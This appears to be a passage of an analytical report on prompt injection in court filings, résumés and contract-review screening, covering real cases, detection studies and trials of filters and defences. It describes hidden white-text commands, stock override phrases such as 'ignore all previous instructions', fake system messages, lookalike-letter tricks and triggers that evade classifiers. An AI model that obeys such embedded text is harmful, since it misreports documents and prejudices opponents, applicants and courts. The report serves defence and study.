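A person found the messages hidden in Elliott's filings. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a court order explaining that two of the filings seemed to have more white space than his others. Koebler attributes the discovery to someone working for the court, while Jones Walker says that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed the extra space on a printout. When Spader asked for an explanation, Elliott hid more messages in his next filings, including a link to a cartoon clip.

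Connecticut's courts don't run AI on filings, so the command could have no effect there. Spader still sanctioned Elliott, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He reasoned that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, and that its integrity requires that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". An opponent can't answer a message that only a machine can read. Spader compared the tactic to using an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror. He also pointed out that the command was aimed at whatever tool any reader might use, including one used by the clinic's lawyers.

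He did not object to litigants using AI honestly, and thought it could help people who can't afford a lawyer. From 6 August, Elliott had to file on paper and in person, which prevents the method from working because white letters don't show on a printed page.

Elliott told Koebler that he had been auditing the court. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the text, and if it did use AI, the system would encounter the text and the audit would have succeeded. The first prediction was wrong, because a human reader discovered the text. He also left out the possibility that a system would obey the command without anyone noticing. An audit could have asked the model to include an unusual but harmless word in its output instead of telling it to side with him.

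### Who notices, and how litigants explain themselves

The table adds three Brazilian cases. Correio Braziliense reports the case from Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, and Estado de Minas describes the two at the Supreme Federal Court. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) gives the lawyer's explanation in the earlier of those two.

| Case | What the hidden text asked for | Who or what found it | Explanation offered |
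|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | A superficial defence | Galileu or the judge | To protect the client from AI |
| São Paulo | Legal aid, urgent relief and a summons | The court's supervised AI tools | Firm was investigating the origin |
| Ibirité | Summaries in favour of the claimant | Lawyers for the opposing bank | Accidental "technical residue" |
| Supreme Federal Court, first case | Success of the appeal | Unclear | Lawyer admitted it and cited "anguish" |
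| Supreme Federal Court, second case | Refusal of all "GPT" commands | Maria Shield, the court's security module | Lawyer said he did not know of the text |
| Connecticut | Output that agrees with the filing | Judge or court staff | An audit of the court |

The Ibirité command appeared on all 20 pages of an appeal, and the bank's lawyers reported it to the court. An opposing lawyer can catch such a command only by examining the file, because the printed page looks normal.

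Most of those who gave explanations denied wanting to influence the decision or knowing about the text. A court can't tell from the words alone whether such denials are true, though some of the wording is hard to explain as an accident. "Technical residue" might explain a stray fragment left over from a template, but it is a less convincing explanation for a sentence, repeated on every page, that tells a chatbot to favour the claimant against the bank. The second Supreme Federal Court command is more ambiguous, because an order to refuse all commands might have been meant to stop machines from processing the document at all. The justice, Alexandre de Moraes, rejected the plea of ignorance and fined the lawyer R$5,000.

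Public bodies have been caught too. In September 2026 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, fined a municipality 10 per cent of the value of its case after its own attorney signed an appeal that contained a command in white type.

### Forty filings in nearly six million

The Superior Court of Justice has also produced the only large count of hidden commands in court filings. On 20 May 2026 it ordered a police inquiry after its technicians found petitions containing such commands. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports the court's statement that its AI system, STJ Logos, had neutralised the attempts and that the court would record them in the case files from then on. That same week, lawyers from Brasília brought four of its judges a list of 11 criminal cases that showed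 signs of hidden commands. The court had already decided all 11, GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports.

The court knew only about the attempts it had found, and it had only just begun to look for others. Two weeks later, its technology committee heard a "preliminary" analysis of how to detect hidden commands (STJ, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação*, 2026). By 11 November, the court had scanned nearly six million filings. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reports that the software flagged 116 of them and human reviewers confirmed 40.

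That is about seven filings per million. Roughly a third of the flags were confirmed, so if the other 76 filings were harmless, a court that punished filers based on the software alone would have punished more innocent people than guilty ones. The number of commands the scan missed is unknown. *Nota Técnica 2635739* (2026), from Brazil's judicial council (CNJ), lists attachments, metadata and text recovered from scanned images among the places that courts need to protect, and a search for white letters in the main document would not cover all of these.

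### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Hiring offers a far larger sample of people writing for an automated screener. Applicants know that software may read their résumé before any person does, but they usually can't see it or test drafts on it. A trader is in much the same position when drafting terms that an authority will screen with a private tool.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One set of 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and covers July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019. The researchers' main detector works in two stages:

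1. Fixed rules look for text that a person would not see. They flag letters smaller than about 4 points, letters almost the same colour as the background, and areas of text that leave next to no ink on the page.
2. A language model, GPT-5, reads only the flagged passages and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose. Watermark fragments and decorative lettering are common innocent causes.

The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19 per cent of the first set and 0.91 per cent of the second. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86.1 per cent of the flags were correct. Excluding the false flags would lower the overall share from 1.03 to about 0.9 per cent.

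Zhang and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because the detector also misses cases. A second detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, found 41 further cases among the 62,029 résumés that both detectors had processed. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3 per cent among such résumés. At that rate, the detectors would have missed more than twice as many cases as they caught.

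Very little of the concealed text consisted of instructions. The hidden text was only professional content in 90.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the first set and 95.7 per cent in the second. Lists of skills were the most common kind, and some applicants had pasted in the requirements from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues describe some of the hidden work experience as fabricated, but they don't report checking it against the applicants' careers. Some of the hidden skills may be genuine, but an applicant who lists them in white text still gets credit from the software for claims that human readers can't see or question.

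According to the paper's abstract, the practice has grown noticeably in the past one to two years, but the paper's figures show a peak followed by a decline. In the tracking systems, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The number of affected résumés in the matching product kept rising because more people applied. The early cases predate the widespread use of language models in screening. Applicants were already adding keywords that human readers could not see, to get past ordinary keyword searches, and much of the later hidden text seems to continue that habit.

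### Why applicants add qualifications and litigants give commands

Laboratory work on prompt injection has concentrated on commands, which were the most successful of the twelve methods in *JevAdvBench*. The résumés suggest that a test containing only commands would miss most of what applicants do. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. Two detectors found only 7 and 5 per cent of these. The third found 87 per cent, but it flagged so many honest résumés that fewer than 1 per cent of its flags were correct. A hidden list of programming languages reads like any other, so it can be identified only by the fact that it is hidden.

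Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden qualifications are also the more reliable trick. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A sentence like "Hire Me" may be lost in that step, whereas "10 years Python experience" goes into the field the employer searches.

All the court cases in the table involve hidden commands, perhaps because litigants have less to gain from hiding anything else. They can put their facts and arguments in the visible text, where these may persuade the judge as well as the software. Courts may also be more likely to identify hidden commands than other hidden text. A sentence addressed to "artificial intelligence" is easy to recognise as an attack, while a hidden paragraph of ordinary argument might go unnoticed or be mistaken for a formatting error.

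Commands are still much more common in the résumés than in the Superior Court's count. The percentages for the two sets imply about 140 résumés with commands, or some 700 per million, compared with seven per million filings. The difference in risk may explain part of the gap, since lawyers sign their work and can be fined or suspended, while applicants risk little more than rejection. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different methods and nobody has measured how much the court's scan misses.

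The researchers found no machine-optimised attacks, the often meaningless strings that a search program produces, but they looked only at concealed text. If an applicant had used a language model to find visible phrasing that raised their score, neither detector would have flagged it.

### From an attempt to an effect

Hidden text changes a decision only if a program reads the document, the extraction includes the hidden words, the model follows them, no human reviewer corrects the result, and the outcome would have been different without them. In Connecticut, no court program read the filing. In Parauapebas, if Jones Walker is right, Galileu stopped the words before they reached the model, and there was no defence to weaken in any case. The Superior Court says its model did not follow the commands it found. The résumé study does not show how often any of these conditions was met in hiring,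 because the records didn't include employers' decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems.

Successful manipulation would be hard to recognise afterwards. The concealed words stay in the file, so a later audit can find the attempt. This is harder with plain text, the format in which Codex, a national repository of Brazilian court records, held 3.6 billion documents in 2023, according to Sagin. A command would still stand out, but a hidden fact or argument would not, because plain text doesn't record font colour or size. Even when an auditor has the original file, a slanted summary looks much like an ordinary one. To establish an effect, somebody would have to run the document through the same system with and without the hidden passage, which requires a record of the model and instructions the office was using at the time.

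The legal scholar Dierle Nunes told BBC News Brasil that the known cases are the "tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the known cases can't show how many attempts went undetected. Suppose a court's scan catches 90 per cent of commands in white type and nothing else. Forty confirmed filings would then imply about 44 with such commands, but the number with visible wording tuned to the court's software would remain unknown. A rise in confirmed cases could reflect more attempts or more searching, because courts began searching in earnest only after the Parauapebas case made the news.

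Visible wording matters most for consumer contracts, where a trader can reword a void clause without hiding text in white letters. The scans in Brazil and the detectors at hireEZ would find nothing unusual in the reworded clause. The best observational evidence therefore concerns hidden text, which is the easiest kind of manipulation to recognise once somebody looks. There is no comparable count of traders who have reworded unfair terms to get them past a classifier.

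## Which wrong labels do the most harm

An attack success rate counts every wrong label equally, but the errors are not equally serious for the people affected. If a classifier misses a void clause on late-payment interest, a shopper might lose a few euros. If it sends a complaint about a faulty gas heater to the wrong queue for three weeks, a family's health could suffer. An office with limited staff has to decide which of these errors to prevent first.

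### Comparing five failures

The harm from a wrong label depends on how much the person loses, whether anyone can undo the loss, whether the person can notice the error, how many cases one manipulation affects, and whether anyone reviews the decision. The table ranks five failures by their likely effect on one person, starting with the worst. The order is a judgement, and it would change in an office that handles only trivial complaints or only very large claims.

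| Failure | Loss | Can anyone undo it? | Does the person notice? | Cases per manipulation | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent complaint sorted as routine | Possibly health, home or an essential service | Often not | Only as silence | Few, unless the wording spreads | Nobody until its turn comes |
| Filing summarised in the other side's favour | Up to the value of the case | Sometimes, on appeal | Rarely | One, unless a firm reuses the passage | The judge, if they read the filing itself |
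| Genuine claim labelled fraudulent | The payment, plus an accusation of dishonesty | The payment, but not the months without it | Yes | Usually one | Staff, if the claimant objects |
| Honest case delayed by a flooded review queue | Time | No | The delay, but not its cause | Everyone in the queue | Staff, but late |
| Missed unfair clause | Usually small | Usually, by a refund | Hardly ever | Every customer who accepts the template | Usually nobody |

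Labelling an urgent complaint as non-urgent ranks first because the harm happens while the case waits for someone to look at it. Manipulation can cause the same harm indirectly. If staff can handle 20 urgent complaints a day and ten people exaggerate theirs with words that the program treats as urgent, up to ten real emergencies will not be handled that day.

A slanted summary is harder for the victim to notice than a false accusation of fraud, even if the two cost the same amount of money. The accused claimant receives a refusal and can object to it, while a litigant whose filing the program summarised badly receives a judgment that looks like an ordinary defeat. The two errors also tend to have different causes. An opponent gains directly from a slanted summary, but few outsiders gain from making a stranger's honest claim look false. False accusations are more likely to arise when an insurer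 tightens its classifier to catch liars and also catches honest people who write like them.

Attacks can harm applicants without causing any wrong labels if they flood the review queue with extra referrals, as the attacks on Jev's confidence gate did. Suppose staff can review 50 cases a day and 40 honest ones arrive. If attacks add another 30, the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. After 20 working days it holds 400 cases, and an honest applicant at the back waits eight working days longer for the same answer.

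A missed clause may do the least harm to one person but could do the most in total. If it costs each of 100,000 customers €4, they lose €400,000 between them, as much as 40 claimants whom an insurer wrongly refuses €10,000 each. The attack can also spread. Xu and colleagues point out that once somebody has found a universal trigger, anyone can use it without access to the classifier. A consumer authority therefore has good reason to put missed clauses at the top of its own list.

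### A threshold that reflects the costs

A classifier that flags a clause when its score exceeds 0.5 treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for errors with different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a clause is unfair, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive. Passing the clause costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Flagging is cheaper when

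$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}<p\,C_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If missing an unfair clause does nine times as much harm as a false flag, the program should flag any clause whose probability of being unfair is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. It will then flag many clauses that are probably fair. Out of 100 clauses with a 0.15 probability of being unfair, 85 would be fair, so flagging them all would do 85 units of harm, counting each false flag as one unit. Passing them all would miss 15 unfair clauses and do 135 units of harm.

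The costs need not be sums of money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. An office has to measure all costs from the same starting point, and it is easy to forget the time staff spend checking correct flags. If checking any flag costs 1 and a missed clause costs 9, flagging is worthwhile when $9p>1$, so the threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.10 if only false flags are counted. If a missed clause costs only 2, counting correct flags as well raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5.

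Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A missed clause costs more in a contract with more customers. If missing a clause costs 9 in a small shop's terms, it might cost 900 in the terms of a firm with 100 times as many customers, and the threshold would fall to about 0.001. The program would then flag almost every clause, so the authority could simply have a lawyer read the whole contract.

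The rule assumes that the score is a true probability. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, adds that the data must be representative. Legal collections often contain more unlawful clauses than real contracts do, and Elkan shows how to correct for this. If $b$ is the share of void clauses in the training data and $b'$ the share in real contracts, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

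$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities for Braun and Matthes's test clauses, of which 19 per cent were void. In complete contracts, where about 6 per cent of clauses were void, a score of 0.1 would mean only about a 0.03 probability that a clause is void. To flag clauses at a true probability of 0.1, the office would have to set the threshold at 0.29.

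This correction works only if void clauses in real contracts are worded like those in the collection and only their share differs. That assumption fails when a trader rewrites a void clause to evade the classifier.

### What an attack does to the threshold

If 100 of 1,000 clauses are unfair, a classifier with a recall of 80 per cent misses 20 of them. On unfair clauses, an eight-word trigger cut the score of Xu and colleagues' detector from about 80 to 17 per cent. If we read those figures as recall, the trigger raises the number of missed clauses from 20 to 83. If each missed clause counts as nine units of harm, the total rises from 180 to 747 units.

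This assumes that every unfair clause contains the trigger. If only a share $a$ of them do, the classifier misses $20+63a$ clauses, or about 26 when $a = 0.1$. The real share is unknown, but it would probably be highest among traders who earn the most from unfair terms.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the attacker's task harder. The late-payment clause scored 0.82 because the classifier's number for "void" was 1.5 higher than its number for "valid". An attacker has to reduce that difference by 1.5 to lower the score to 0.5, but by 3.7 to lower it to 0.1. The lower threshold still catches the clause if the attack leaves its score at 0.3, which the higher one would miss, but both miss it if the score falls to 0.02.

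Xu and colleagues did not publish the scores of the attacked clauses, so their experiment can't show how many a threshold of 0.1 would have caught. It may have missed many, because their search continues after the score falls below 0.5. An attacker who learns that the office uses 0.1 can also keep searching until the clause scores below that.

Lowering the threshold adds review work even when it catches no more unfair clauses. Suppose it flags another 90 of the 900 fair clauses. It must then catch at least ten more unfair ones to be worthwhile. It will easily do so if many attacked clauses still score between 0.1 and 0.5. If the attack has pushed them all below 0.1, the office has 90 more false positives to review and still misses the attacked clauses.

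### Two decisions that courts overturned

Two American judgments from 2026 show how an automated reading of a text can contribute to a wrong decision. Neither case involved an attacker.

In the larger case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge ruled on the loss of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). According to McMahon (2026), officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) ended the grants in April 2025. NEH staff had already marked which of the agency's grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each grant marked as not involving it, a DOGE official gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters.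 He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague opened the scholars' applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. It also answered yes for a pilot scheme to digitise books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, later testified that this explanation mischaracterised the grant. At the time, he had asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanations showed no DEI component, but the two DOGE officials rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

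One scholar lost a fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the agency. Others said their grants had required them to take leave from their jobs. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, the ruling came 13 months after the terminations and did not require the government to pay immediately.

McMahon struck down the terminations because she found that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them, not because ChatGPT had made mistakes. Some of these grants might have ended without ChatGPT, because the officials also wanted to cut projects that did not fit the new administration's priorities. But the answers to one yes-or-no question overrode the work of specialists across hundreds of files, and a reviewer who noticed errors had no power to correct them.

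The other case concerned one student, Orion Newby, a first-year with autism at Adelphi University in New York State. In November 2024 a professor gave a zero to an essay that Newby had worked on with a tutor from a university support programme. Turnitin, a service that estimates whether software wrote a text, had given the essay an AI score of 100 per cent. Newby's parents used two other detectors, and both put the chance that software wrote it at zero.

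The university official who issued the misconduct finding also rejected the appeal, and did not consider the two contrary results. The professor told Newby that he had expected the official's team to make its own decision. In January 2026, the court annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

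In Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi, Marber ruled on the university's evidence and procedure, not on whether Turnitin was wrong. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI, but the judgment doesn't include that finding. Newsday notes that, according to the lawsuit, the university relied only partly on the software.

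Newby's case resembles that of an honest claimant accused of fraud. The immediate penalty was only a workshop on plagiarism, but CBS News reports that a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion. He knew about the accusation within days and his parents could hire a lawyer, yet removing the finding took almost 14 months. Someone without a lawyer might have accepted the finding.

### Who pays for a stricter classifier

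Honest writers also pay when an office tightens a classifier against manipulation. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define this cost as the social burden:

$$\mathcal{B}_{+}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

Here $y=1$ means that a person deserves to be accepted, $f(x')=1$ means that the classifier accepts the version $x'$, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change, as before. The burden is therefore the minimum cost of getting accepted, averaged over deserving people. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a classifier that is more robust to gaming than the ordinary best classifier always imposes a higher burden.

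Some people can have to do more rewriting than others to get a genuine claim recognized as genuine. Suppose an insurer's program scores claims from 0 to 1 for how genuine they look. Of two genuine claims, one by a native speaker scores 0.60 and one by someone writing in a second language scores 0.45. Raising the score by 0.1 takes the native speaker one hour of rewriting and the second-language writer two.

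| Score needed to pass | Native speaker | Second-language writer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 0.7 | 1 hour | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold widens the gap in burden between two groups when one starts with lower scores. They prove separately that the gap also widens when the same change is harder for one group to make, and they expect the two effects to compound. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold widened the gap in burden in this sample too, under an assumption about how hard each point is to gain. The credit data support the assumption about unequal starting points, but they don't show how large the effect would be for written claims.

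Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study what happens when one group can manipulate its scores more easily than another and the classifier must apply the same rule to both. Suppose a claim deserves to pass if its honest score is at least 0.5. Richer claimants can pay someone to raise their score by 0.3, but poorer ones can raise theirs by only 0.1. If the insurer sets the threshold at 0.7, an undeserving richer claimant who starts at 0.4 can pass, while a deserving poorer one who starts at 0.55 fails. A threshold of 0.8 would stop every undeserving claimant but reject more deserving poorer ones. At 0.6, every deserving claimant could pass, but so could richer ones who start as low as 0.3. Hu and colleagues find that the institution's best choice wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged group.

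In one model, subsidised help with writing often improves the institution's accuracy, but in some cases it leaves both groups worse off, including the one that receives the subsidy, because the institution adjusts its classifier in response. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives a more hopeful numerical example, in which a decision-maker greatly reduces both manipulation and unfairness, with little loss to itself, by giving different weights to its goals. Both results depend on the models' assumptions, and an office would need to know its applicants' real costs before relying on either.

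In contract screening, a large platform can pay lawyers to test many wordings, while a small shop may have copied its terms from a template. If the authority lowers its threshold to 0.1, the shop is more likely to have to defend or rewrite a lawful clause. For similar conflicts, Milli and colleagues suggest a compromise threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that best resists it. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change how they appear to a classifier, but false claims also use up aid that others need.

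Some writers may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Milli and colleagues describe a program that treats grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so the program underrates qualified people among them. If frequent errors appeared in 10 per cent of honest claims by native speakers and 60 per cent of those by second-language writers, an insurer that treated frequent errors as a sign of fraud would wrongly flag honest claims from the second group six times as often. Dialect could have the same effect if the training texts were mostly in the standard language.

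That example shows how the error could arise, but it is not a measurement. A plagiarism expert said in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* that students with learning differences are especially vulnerable because their writing may look unusual to a detector, but this opinion is not a measurement either. In his lawsuit, Newby argued nearly the opposite, that intensive tutoring had made his style polished enough to look artificial.

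### What a human reviewer can repair

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, gives some reason to doubt that having a person check the program's output will prevent most of the harm from its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the program did not flag.

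In contract screening, a lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses can correct the false positives but won't see the unfair clauses the classifier missed. In the example of 1,000 clauses, even a lawyer who made no mistakes would leave 83 unfair clauses undetected.

False positives are easier to fix, but only if the reviewer makes the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An office could create the same problem by letting staff confirm a fraud label with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it.

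*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. If this holds for caseworkers, an attacker who floods the review queue will delay honest cases and make wrong labels more likely to pass review.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed: in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none. A consumer authority's lawyers, reading clauses in their own field, are more like these experts, so they will probably reject most false flags if they have enough time. A clerk who checks hundreds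 of complaint labels a day, or a manager with no legal training, would probably accept more wrong labels.

Some ways of presenting the output help reviewers more than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the program's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A lawyer can check a flag that points to "six percentage points above the base rate" against the law in seconds. But a judge has to read a whole 5,000-word filing to find out whether a summary of it leaves out the opponent's best argument, so checking the summary takes the work it was supposed to save.

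## Trials of defences

Four kinds of defence can apply before anyone acts on a document's label. Software can clean the file, a filter can search the text for commands, the prompt can separate the document from the office's instructions, and the developer can train the model to withstand altered wording. In published trials, cleaning and the best filters caught most hidden text and known commands. Training reduced the damage from reworded text, but much of it remained. Only one defence against flawed arguments has been tested, and it works by ignoring the people who make them.

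### Comparing the file with the page

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that compares the text extracted from a file with the text a person sees on the page:

1. It splits the document into short blocks and looks for wording close to a list of ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review".
2. When a block looks suspicious, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs character recognition on the image.
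3. It reports any suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the words were hidden. Murray tried white letters, tiny type, text off the page, text behind a picture and fonts that draw every letter as a blank, and the tool caught them all. It also caught the hidden commands in all 113 real documents he collected, most of them CVs and research papers. On 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms.

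The perfect recall partly reflects how the test documents were found. Murray found most of the 113 documents through web searches for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list. Hidden lists of skills, which were far more common than commands in the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied, would not match the list, so the tool would never check whether they were visible. An office could run the comparison on every block, but that would take longer, and any recognition error could cause a false alarm. The tool already needed 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one such laptop would need 13 years to process the nearly six million filings that Brazil's Superior Court scanned. At the same false-alarm rate, those filings would produce about 5,500 false alarms alongside the 40 confirmed commands.

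Cleaning has to happen before or during extraction, because plain text no longer shows which words were invisible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detection on 2,919 synthetic one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden commands. A filter that received only the extracted text found 25 per cent of the commands. A detector that also used the position, size and rendering of the words found 971 of 973, with false positives on 4 per cent of the harmless files. It did worse on some hiding methods excluded from its training. When the command was in an acrostic, it did worse than chance, ranking the attacked file as more suspicious than its harmless twin only 42 per cent of the time.

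Deleting all invisible text would also remove the layer of recognised text that scanned documents often carry to make them searchable. Comparing invisible text with the visible page keeps this layer, because its words match the visible ones.

A defence also needs to remove or replace deceptive characters. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post that passes a hate-speech detector once look-alikes, including a Cyrillic and a Cherokee letter, replace some of the letters in "trash". The word looks the same to a reader, but the classifier receives different tokens. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) deletes invisible characters and turns look-alikes back into ordinary Latin letters. Together with removing hidden text, this takes a fraction of a millisecond for a short résumé, so an office can do it for every document. It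 doesn't correct ordinary misspellings, and a court that accepts filings in Greek or Bulgarian would have to limit the letter conversion to words that mix alphabets.

Cleaning a text does not affect what the writer leaves in plain view. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. On one of them, even a single visible sentence of praise, with no new qualification, moved a résumé up about four places out of ten among equally qualified candidates.

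### Eleven filters on legal contracts

An injection filter is usually a small classifier that reads the extracted text and flags passages that look like commands to a language model. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven such filters on contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software. They used 683 commercial contracts from the company's service and 510 from CUAD, a public collection of contracts filed with the US securities regulator.

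The researchers wrote 14 attack passages and inserted each into 60 contracts from each collection. The passages are meant to make an AI reviewer give a wrong answer, or none, when asked whether the contract contains service-level commitments, such as a guaranteed response time.

| Group | Passages | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised directions | 9 | Orders to ignore earlier instructions; fake system messages; a fake end to the document followed by new instructions; a "drafting note" to reviewers; clauses telling AI systems what to record, cite or leave out |
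| Unauthorised scope claims | 3 | Statements that lawyers have already approved the terms, or that a side letter contains them and they are outside the review |
| Harmless controls | 2 | An ordinary clause about sending notices; a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's effective date |

The controls show whether a filter detects attacks or just reacts to inserted text. The request for the effective date is the harder control because it gives a machine an order but does no harm.

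Each filter scored a contract in passages of 512 tokens (2,048 for two of the filters) and flagged the whole contract if any passage scored above 0.5. This rule makes false positives more frequent per contract than per passage. The median contract had 13 passages, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of passages, with independent errors, would wrongly flag 12 per cent of contracts of that length. The table gives the false-positive rate on unaltered contracts, then the recall on unauthorised directions with the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false positives. All figures are percentages.

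| Filter | False positives, private | False positives, CUAD | Recall, private | Recall, CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 8.6 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 31.3 |
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 17.4 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TestSavant | 78.6 | 78.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| deepset | 91.4 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DistilBERT | 92.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
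| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4 | 11.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Five search patterns | 0.3 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The last row shows results for a simple program, included for comparison, that looks for phrases such as "disregard previous". No filter beat it on both false positives and recall. Horizon Labs' filter, trained on commands inside documents, had the highest recall. It ranked attacked contracts above their originals about 90 per cent of the time, but it also ranked contracts with harmless insertions above their originals 73 per cent of the time on CUAD and 83 per cent on the private contracts. It was therefore responding in large part to the presence of any inserted text.

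The filters missed almost all scope claims, which contain no order to detect. A reviewer that accepts such a claim will still reach the same wrong answer as one that obeys a command. The filters also missed some commands when they were embedded in contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four chat-style commands when it read them alone, but only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained those three.

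### Why "notwithstanding" looks like a command

"Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" gives a contract clause priority over any other clause that conflicts with it. "Ignore all previous instructions" is meant to give one instruction to a language model priority over others in the same way. Contracts are also full of "shall", and some now contain legitimate directions to AI reviewers. An injected override differs from a lawful one because its purpose is to make the reader misreport the terms, not to settle which term binds the parties.

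Heimann and colleagues used 504 sentences that varied the purpose, wording and addressee separately to test how well filters detect this difference. Adding either the "notwithstanding" phrase or the "ignore" phrase raised ProtectAI v2's average score from 0.54 to almost 1, which is consistent with its high false-positive rate. But "notwithstanding" changed the other ten filters' scores by less than 0.2, so it can't explain most of the false positives. The deepset and DistilBERT filters flagged nearly any contract passage longer than about 20 tokens.

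Whether an instruction was harmful made little difference to how often most filters flagged it. Wolf Defender flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones with matching wording, and the difference was no more than 14 points for any other filter. Seven of the eleven filters gave text a lower score when it named an AI system as the addressee, though such wording should usually raise suspicion.

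### A detector in two stages

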